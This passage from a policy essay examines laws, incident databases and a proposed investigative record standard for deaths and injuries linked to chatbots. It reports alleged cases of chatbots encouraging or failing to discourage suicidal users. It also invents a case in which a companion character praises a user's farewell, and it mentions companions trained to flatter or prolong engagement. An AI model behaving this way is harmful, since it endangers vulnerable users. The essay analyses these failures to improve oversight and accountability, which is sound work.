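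SB 243, also in force since January 2026, fits Leo's situation much better. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines partly by whether they can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A general-purpose assistant that remembers its users probably qualifies, because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and the law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Companies must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services.

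From 1 July 2027, companies must also report once a year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals the company issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain personal information, and the office will post the data online. The company's total would include Leo's 40 referrals, but his death would not appear in the report.

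A total like this is hard to interpret. Suppose two services each have ten million users, 1% of whom are at risk of suicide during the year. One service detects 90% of them and refers each person once, for a total of 90,000 referrals. The other detects 30% and makes 30,000. Judged by referrals alone, the second service would seem three times as safe, although it missed 70,000 people at risk and the first missed 10,000. As in the Raine case, the count also doesn't show what the chatbot wrote after each referral.

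An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to report how often their chatbots started conversations about suicide, a figure that would have measured the product's behaviour rather than its users' distress. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed.

Unlike SB 53, SB 243 gives people a right to sue. Anyone injured by a violation can seek an injunction, legal fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The case for Leo's family would depend largely on what counts as a violation. The company would clearly be in breach if it had no protocol, but if it had a reasonable one that failed with Leo, it could argue that the law requires it to have a protocol, not to make every reply safe. The family would need discovery to find out how well the protocol worked, but SB 243 does not require the company to keep any chats.

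### New York: 72 hours, but for other harms

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought its definitions close to those in SB 53. Large developers will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish its own annual reports.

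New York's three-day deadline is much shorter than California's, but it would make no difference to Leo's family because the law covers roughly the same incidents. Those include the theft of a model that leads to someone's injury, but not a suicide after seven months of conversation with a chatbot.

New York's companion chatbot law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that the chatbot is not human. The law applies to systems that simulate a lasting relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about a user's feelings. It might also cover general-purpose assistants, though less clearly than California's law does.

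New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for violations. But the law doesn't require companies to send the state any reports, not even a count of referrals, so nothing in it will alert the attorney general to Leo's death. It also doesn't give families their own right to sue.

### Federal orders, and bills in Washington and Ottawa

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It acted under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The questions covered how the companies make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm before and after release, and handle what users tell their chatbots.

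The orders can cover records that no incident report would contain, such as tests from before a product's release. If an answer revealed warnings about long conversations, it would matter to many families. But the inquiry is mainly about children and teenagers, and the companies do not have to report each new death. The FTC protects confidential business information, though it may publish general findings. It can also open a separate investigation if the answers suggest that a company misled consumers.

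Senators introduced the GUARD Act, one of the best-known chatbot bills in Congress, in October 2025. It would require companies to check users' ages and would ban AI companions for minors. As introduced, it wouldn't require anyone to report a death, and its main protections wouldn't apply to a 41-year-old man.

Canada came closer to a general duty with its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Companies responsible for "high-impact" systems would have had to notify a minister if a system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament, so it was not in force when OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account that June. Even if the bill had passed, the duty would have applied to general-purpose chatbots only if regulations treated them as high-impact.

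### The laws side by side

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Records required | Public or secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident, including a death the system may have caused | 10 days for a death | National authority or AI Office | Event logs, at least six months | No duty to publish |
| EU, Article 55 and code | Providers of the most advanced models | Serious incident, including a death the model may have contributed to | 10 days for a death, under the code | AI Office | Incident documentation, five years | No duty to publish |
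| California SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent threat | Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement for an imminent threat | No chat logs | Secret, with annual summaries |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot companies | None; annual count of crisis referrals | 1 July each year, from 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention | No chat logs | Public |
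| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No chat logs | Annual reports by the office |
| New York companion law | Nobody | – | – | – | No chat logs | – |
| FTC orders | Seven named companies | The order itself | Set in the order | FTC | Answers to the FTC's questions | Mostly confidential |

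The gaps exist partly because the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and modelled it on product safety law. That approach works well for software with one obvious purpose, such as ranking job applicants, but badly for a chatbot that helps someone with a spreadsheet in the morning and discusses suicide with him at night. When legislators later added rules for general-purpose models, they concentrated on the largest ones.

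In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, concentrates on transparency about extreme risks. A reasonable argument for treating catastrophes separately is that a lawsuit can compensate one family, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands, so the state needs a warning beforehand. Legislators could also expect a high reporting threshold to produce few enough reports for a small office to read carefully.

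SB 243 and New York's companion law rely mainly on prevention, and on lawsuits or penalties if it fails. Lawsuits and penalties require someone to notice the harm and connect it to the chatbot. Megan Garcia and the Raines made that connection only after searching their children's phones and accounts. Leo was an adult who lived alone, and if his sister had not found the chats, people outside the company might never have known about them.

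### Should companies have to report deaths like Leo's?

The main reason to require reports is that individual families can't see a pattern. Suppose a company normally learns of two suicides a month in which its chatbot may have played a part, and then learns of ten in the month after an update. If the rate had stayed the same and the deaths were independent, a month with ten or more would occur by chance about once in 20,000 months. A lawyer representing one of the families might know of only that family's case, but a regulator with all ten reports would have a good reason to examine the update.

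Ten reports still wouldn't prove that the update caused the deaths. News coverage of one lawsuit might lead other families to search their relatives' phones, which would increase the number of reports even if the number of deaths hadn't changed. A regulator would need to compare both the dates of the deaths and the dates the company heard about them.

Medical device reporting is probably the best precedent. American manufacturers must generally tell the Food and Drug Administration within 30 days when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death, even if they have no proof that it did. Regulators can then find faults that no single hospital would notice, and the public can search most of the reports.

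Supporters of wider reporting also compare chatbots with aircraft. Aviation law requires recorders on airliners, and independent investigators examine them after a crash. A duty to report a chatbot death would copy only part of that system, because the company would still write the account of its own product. Unless the company had to record the context and an investigator could read it, the regulator would often receive an explanation it could not check. The AI Office's powers to inspect companies and preserve data could provide some of these safeguards.

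Aviation is also an imperfect comparison because airliners rarely crash, and when one does, the aircraft was clearly involved. Suicide is common and usually has several causes. About 49,000 people in the United States died by suicide in 2023. If a third of them had used a chatbot in their last month, a rule requiring a report for each of those deaths would produce about 16,000 reports a year, and most of those people might have used the chatbot only for recipes or work.

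A rule based on conversations would be far worse. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. The Food and Drug Administration receives more than two million reports a year about all medical devices and already struggles with reports that are late, incomplete or hard to interpret.

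A much narrower rule could require a company to report only when it receives credible notice of a death or grave injury and finds that the person had recently discussed suicide or violence with the chatbot. This would cover Leo but exclude someone who had only asked for recipes. It would miss deaths that nobody connects to a chatbot, but those are hard to find without tracking users after they stop logging in.

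Regulators should collect reports even when causation is uncertain, but the reports should be worded carefully to reflect that uncertainty. A company rarely knows within ten days why someone died, and it may never know. Under the "may have contributed" standard, the company reports a suspicion, which an investigation can later confirm or reject. The risk is that journalists or politicians will treat a count of suspicions as a count of deaths caused by chatbots. A company with twice as many reports may also have twice as many users, or make it easier for families to get in touch. Regulators should therefore publish the number of users beside the number of reports and avoid ranking companies by the raw totals.

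Privacy is a more serious objection. Leo never agreed to let a government read his chats, and a duty to report could discourage people from confiding in a chatbot, much as a duty to warn the police could. But a regulator doesn't need the whole conversation to notice a pattern. The first report could omit Leo's name and give the dates, the model version, the type of harm and a summary of the relevant replies, while the company kept the full record sealed. Public versions should leave out methods of suicide, because describing them can lead to imitation.

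Companies also fear that a report will be used as evidence against them in a lawsuit. The European Commission's template for reports on general-purpose models states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. The template would not bind an American judge, and a plaintiff's lawyer would ask for the report in discovery.

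If companies are afraid enough, they may avoid learning about deaths, for example by giving families no address to write to. They may also protect themselves in ways that hurt users. If a chatbot answers every sad message with a hotline number, the company will have a high referral count to report under SB 243, but people may stop telling the chatbot how they feel.

American aviation law offers a partial answer. It keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the probable cause of a crash out of damages suits but lets families use the underlying facts. Legislators could protect a chatbot company's first report in the same way while leaving the chats, classifier scores and reviewers' notes open to discovery. The company could then speculate honestly about what went wrong without depriving the family of evidence it would otherwise have had. Penalties for failing to report would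 have to be large enough that companies couldn't save money by staying silent.

Any such duty should also require a hold on the user's account data as soon as the notice arrives. Leo's deleted chat would then still be available even if the regulator took months to read the report.

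## What an investigator's record should contain: incident databases and a proposed standard

Without a duty to report deaths like Leo's, anyone looking for a pattern has to start with public databases. These draw mostly on news stories and rarely show why an incident happened.

### What the public databases hold

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a US nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database. Contributors send in articles, court filings and other public sources, and editors group everything about one event under a single incident number. According to Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), an entry contains a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and the names of the developer, deployer, harmed parties and systems involved.

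The editors record public allegations and do not decide whether they are true. An entry's title normally keeps a word such as "allegedly" unless a court or regulator makes a finding or the company admits the event. A settlement without an admission does not remove that wording, so the entry on Sewell Setzer may always describe an allegation. For chatbots, editors look for a consequence beyond an offensive or false reply, such as psychological injury or repeated harmful interaction, and ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Nobody can reliably answer that question about a suicide from a newspaper article, so an entry is poor evidence of causation.

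The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and mostly automated monitor. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the method the OECD adopted in November 2024. A news service grouped articles into events, and OpenAI models sorted about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. Another model then wrote the summaries.

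Those models can present allegations as fact. The summary in OECD's *Google Sued After Gemini AI Chatbot Allegedly Encourages Suicide and Violent Acts* (2026) correctly attributes the claims to the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who killed himself. But the explanation below it states that the chatbot's interactions with him "directly led to harm", although its source was a report of a lawsuit.

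The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later coverage is likely to become a separate event. Setzer died in February 2024, but an entry from October 2025, OECD's *AI Chatbot Conversations Linked to Teen Suicide in the US* (2025), also appears to be about his death. The Senate hearing where his mother spoke has its own entry, OECD's *Parents Testify to Congress After Teen Suicides Linked to AI Chatbots* (2025). The AI Incident Database instead attaches later coverage to the original incident, and its entry on Setzer lists 38 reports.

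The AI Incident Database's entry on an 11-year-old Character.AI user, known only as R, has one report. The entry records that R's mother reportedly contacted the company in December 2024, that *The Washington Post* published the story a year later, and that editors created the entry in May 2026. They dated the incident to June 2024, so anyone who used the database in early 2026 to count 2024 incidents would have missed it.

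The OECD has also designed a reporting form that governments could share. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 fields, seven of them mandatory: title, description, the AI system's role, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The system's name and version, the date and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional. The form has no separate field for a transcript or log, though a submitter could upload one as supporting material. Having few mandatory fields makes it easier for ordinary people to report, but a valid report could omit which chatbot was involved.

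### Twelve entries and a count of up to 110,025

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to use both databases to count the conversations each year in which a US user sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. A language model read each entry in the AI Incident Database, decided whether it matched, and estimated the lowest and highest number of harms it described. The researchers then added up the estimates.

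The model found two full matches for 2024, each describing one suicide. It found 12 for 2025, with a total of 10,014 to 110,025. Six of these were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three described broad patterns. Two of the three that described broad patterns account for nearly the whole total.

One of the two is probably an entry based on CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* (2025), which reported research into chatbot characters designed to promote harmful behaviour. The entry's title mentions "at least 10,000" chatbots. The other is probably the AI Incident Database's *Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions*, based on OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of users a week show signs of distress. If the round numbers came from these two entries, the other ten add up to between 14 and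 25.

Neither of the large numbers counts harmful conversations. Ten thousand characters could have had no conversations with suicidal Americans, or a million of them. OpenAI's estimate counts users in distress, most of whom may have received a sensible reply. The lower figure is therefore not a reliable minimum, although Mengesha and colleagues treat the database totals as a minimum. Under their current guide, the editors would normally class such general claims as "issues" rather than incidents.

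The OECD monitor had the opposite problem, with many entries for few events. It produced 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

Mengesha and colleagues made a separate estimate from usage figures. They applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of possible suicidal planning to all US chatbot users. From OpenAI's test results, they estimated that 60% of ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, and that this share fell to 8% by the end of the year. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of such conversations, harmful or not, tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about a third.

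The method gives about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024, with 34 million weekly users (34 million × 0.15% × 60%), and about 29,000 in December 2025, with 243 million (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). On these assumptions, the weekly number rose until July 2025 and then fell back to about where it had started. The yearly totals don't show this sharp reversal. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

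These figures depend on OpenAI's tests, which used deliberately "challenging" conversations and so may overstate how often ChatGPT failed with ordinary users. Other companies' chatbots may also have behaved differently. But even if the estimate for 2025 is 100 times too high, 40,000 conversations met the definition, while the database had six individual cases.

Mengesha and colleagues attribute the gap to a series of filters. Someone must detect the harm, connect it to AI, keep a record and tell someone who will publish it. The people who run the database must then find the report and judge it to be within scope. If half the cases that reached each of these six filters passed it, only one in 64 would enter the database.

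A lawsuit gets a case through most of the filters, because lawyers identify the chatbot, preserve the messages and file a public document that journalists can quote. Leo's sister connected his death to a chatbot and kept the older chats, but the case would go no further unless she told a reporter or submitted a public account. Someone who felt worse for a week after a cruel reply would probably not tell anyone. The databases are therefore useful for finding examples of what can go wrong, but a rise from two entries to 12 is very weak evidence that chatbots are becoming more dangerous.

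### Working back from possible causes

Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases lack the logs and system details needed to find a cause. Their framework starts with the possible causes and lists the records that could test each one. The examples in this table apply it to a companion chatbot.

| Type of factor | Possible fault | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System: training data and feedback, training method, system prompt, surrounding code | Training rewarded flattery; code cut an instruction from the context | System prompt, logs of each component, change logs, training documentation |
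| Contextual: task, information, tools | The character's role conflicted with a safety rule; a memory entry was out of date | User's messages, retrieved text, records of any tools |
| Cognitive error: observation, understanding, decision or action | The model overlooked a warning, or misread a farewell as good news | The model's replies and any written reasoning |

Replies, written reasoning and timestamps can help test for system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. A system or contextual factor usually lies behind a cognitive error, so an investigator who finds that a chatbot misread a farewell still has to ask why. Written reasoning may help, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

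The proposed standard divides the records between a first report and a private file. The first report would contain the model version, harmless settings, links to public documentation, basic facts about any tools, and a redacted log. The private file would contain the full logs, change logs, and training details. For serious incidents, investigators might also need to run the original system, perhaps at the company's offices.

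Companies would keep full logs for a default period, and longer if an investigation required it. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's policy of keeping detected violations longer than ordinary messages as a reasonable model. They also suggest longer periods for risky uses, such as financial decisions, even when no one has reported harm. A conversation about suicide on a companion service would be an obvious equivalent, though the privacy case against long retention is also strongest for such conversations. They propose strict limits on which customers can use services that store nothing. A companion app for teenagers seems a poor candidate.

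Because the framework is about agents, some of it matters less for a companion chatbot. A chatbot that only talks has no shopping cart or bank login to document, so most of the questions about tools don't apply, except those about memory lookups and web searches. The questions about system prompts, surrounding code, information and model versions still apply almost unchanged.

The idea of a cognitive error is harder to transfer because it assumes an intended task. An agent that books the wrong flight has clearly failed, but a companion character that keeps a lonely user talking until 4 a.m. may be doing what its maker trained it to do. An investigator who looked only for malfunctions would miss this, though the framework can still treat it as a system factor because it lists feedback that rewards human approval as a possible cause.

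For companion services, the framework also needs fields for replies the user edited or regenerated, which mattered in the Garcia case, and for what human reviewers knew, which matters in the Tumbler Ridge case. It treats an incident as a task that went wrong, but harm from a companion may build up over months, so the record should cover how the conversation changed over time as well as the last reply.

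### A record for an invented case

Ana, 22, has talked for five months with Rowan, a character another user created on a companion app. The app runs on a model from a different company. At 23:14 on 3 May 2026, Ana writes that she has finished her letters and finally feels calm. Rowan replies that it is proud of her. She attempts suicide that night and survives. On 6 May her brother, with her permission, exports the chat and complains to the app's maker and a regulator.

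The table shows the finished record. "Regulator" means what the regulator could fill in from complaints and public information, before ordering anyone to hand over records.

| Field | Entry | Family | Regulator | App's maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Suicide attempt, night of 3 May; survived | Yes | From the family | Only after the complaint |
| Ana's circumstances | Sleeping badly since March; stopped seeing her counsellor in April | Yes | From the family | Only what she typed |
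| Service and character | Companion app; Rowan, made by another user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transcript | 5,200 messages over five months | Yes | From the family | Yes |
| Edits and regenerated replies | None in the last week | Partly, from labels | Partly | Yes |
| Model version and settings | Version 4.1b; temperature 0.9 | No | No | Yes, with its supplier's help |
| Character's definition | Includes "Rowan never lectures" | No | No | Yes |
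| Context of the last reply | Latest 110 messages; safety instruction missing | No | No | If logged |
| Memory on 3 May | "Ana is writing to her family" | Current version only | Current version only | If it keeps old versions |
| Safety classifier | Score of 0.62; alerts begin at 0.80 | No | No | Yes |
| Human review | None before 6 May | No | No | Yes |
| Change log | Code for building the context changed on 29 April | No | No | Yes |
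| Similar complaints | Two others since 29 April | No | If people reported them | Its own users only |

The family can fully complete four of the 13 fields. Ana's brother could also fill in all seven mandatory fields on the OECD's form, but neither record would explain why Rowan praised her. From the transcript alone, the obvious explanation is a cognitive error, in which the model failed to recognise a farewell.

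The maker's records point to an earlier cause. The app had an instruction to respond to signs of suicide with concern and a crisis line. On 29 April a programmer moved it from the system prompt to the start of the chat history. The code that trims long chats removes the oldest text first, so it began deleting the instruction. New users' chats still included the instruction, but it was gone for people who had talked with a character for months.

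An investigator could test this by replaying Ana's last message 100 times under each of three conditions. Suppose Rowan praises her in 58 replies with the original context, in 31 with "Rowan never lectures" removed, and in 6 with the safety instruction restored instead. In that case, the missing instruction explains most of the problem, and the character's definition made it worse. The definition could count as a system factor, because it is part of the prompt, or as a contextual one, because an outsider wrote it. Ezell and colleagues advise choosing the category that best helps identify a fix. Here the maker could stop creators' instructions from overriding safety rules, so I would class it as a system factor.

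The two other complaints matter more to the regulator than to Ana's family. If both came from long-standing users, the regulator should ask the maker how many other chats had lost the instruction, without waiting for a full explanation of Ana's case.

Investigators should record why a field has no data. A blank beside "safety classifier" could mean that the app had no classifier, or that its operator had deleted the score or refused to provide it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun similarly advise investigators to document gaps in access as part of their findings. They also list normal operation as a possible cause, since a model can produce something harmful when nobody has attacked it and every component works as designed.

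### Logs that reveal tampering

Ana's record is only useful if the maker's entries are genuine. Someone at the company could lower the classifier score after the complaint arrived, or change the date of the code update. Chained hashes, which Xing and colleagues use in their signed chat records, make such changes detectable. The software computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

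hash(n) = H(hash(n − 1) + entry(n))

If an employee later altered entry 5,180 of 5,200, its hash and the 20 after it would change. But the company controls the software, so it could recompute all 21. To guard against this, the company would send its latest hash to an outside timestamping service every hour. The service signs the hash with the time and never receives the conversation. By the time Ana's brother complained, three days after the attempt, the company could no longer produce a different log that matched the signed hash.

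A large service could use one timestamp to cover all its users. Software can combine hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. With a billion entries, an investigator would need only 30 other hashes, or about one kilobyte, to check that a particular entry was included. Web browsers already rely on public logs built this way to detect fraudulent security certificates.

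Storage is cheap, since a billion entries a day at 32 bytes a hash would take up about 12 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard disk. Engineering would cost more, because every component has to write its entries in order, and an entry lost in a server crash could look like tampering.

Deletion is a more serious problem. A company can delete a message and keep its hash, which preserves the chain. But someone could recover a short deleted message, such as "yes", by hashing guesses until one matches. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing prevents this, provided the company deletes that number along with the message. European regulators might still treat the remaining hash as personal data.

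The main objection to chained hashes is that they guard against companies rewriting logs, which is a less common problem than missing records. The disputes in the Garcia, Raine and Adams suits have been about messages that users edited or companies withheld. Hashes also can't recover context that nobody logged, so companies should record the context first and add the hashes afterwards. Better records would help companies too, since Character.AI could have used a timestamped log to support its claim that Setzer had rewritten some replies.

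### An independent investigator

Even a complete and genuine record needs someone to interpret it. Ezell and colleagues want governments to build the technical capacity to do this, as they have in aviation, and to create secure channels for sharing sensitive logs. They note that regulators may lack the expertise, and that confidential investigations need some public accountability, such as partial release of the data or regular reports on trends.

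The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the usual model. It investigates crashes and makes recommendations but does not regulate airlines. Congress separated it completely from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s, partly because an investigator may have to criticise the regulator. The same reasoning applies to chatbots. If a user died after the EU's AI Office had reviewed the company's safety plan, the office would have an interest in finding the plan sound.

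An investigator for chatbots would need the power to order a company to preserve records, copy them and run the original model. It would also need a way to learn about cases. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports with standardised contents. Citizen reports would matter most for companion services, since Ana's brother knew about the harm before the app's maker did.

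Suppose, using invented figures, that the body receives 500 credible reports a year, spends two working days screening each one, and fully investigates 30 at 200 working days each. That comes to 7,000 working days a year, or about 32 full-time investigators. At $250,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $8 million a year. The body would have to choose cases that might reveal a new kind of failure, so most families would not get a full investigation.

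Finding the staff may be harder than finding the money, because AI companies pay people with these skills far more than governments do. The NTSB partly solves this by letting manufacturers contribute engineers, while excluding lawyers and insurers. Chatbot companies could also contribute engineers, but those engineers would know the systems so much better than outsiders that they might steer the investigation towards a cause that suits the company. Public investigators should therefore choose the tests and keep the raw results.

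A safety investigator's goal may also conflict with what families want. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists policy goal as one of seven dimensions on which reporting systems can differ. A body that aims to prevent further deaths may promise engineers confidentiality so that they speak openly, but a family trying to prove negligence wants the engineers' names and emails. The body could publish its technical findings and leave the underlying records open to legal discovery, but engineers would then have less reason to be candid.

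An investigator's record should also leave out any judgment about why someone died. A coroner can examine medical history, relationships and money problems, which a specialist in language models is poorly qualified to weigh. In Ana's case, the investigator could establish that a code change removed a safety instruction and made a dangerous reply about ten times as likely. But replays can't show whether a different reply would have stopped her.

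Jurisdiction would be a problem in cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the victims were in Canada and the company's records were presumably in California. International aviation rules generally put the country where a crash happened in charge and let the country that built the aircraft take part. Governments could agree on similar rules for chatbots, but chatbots have no treaty organisation to write them, as aviation did. Until such rules exist, a Canadian investigator would depend on American courts or the company's cooperation to get the logs.
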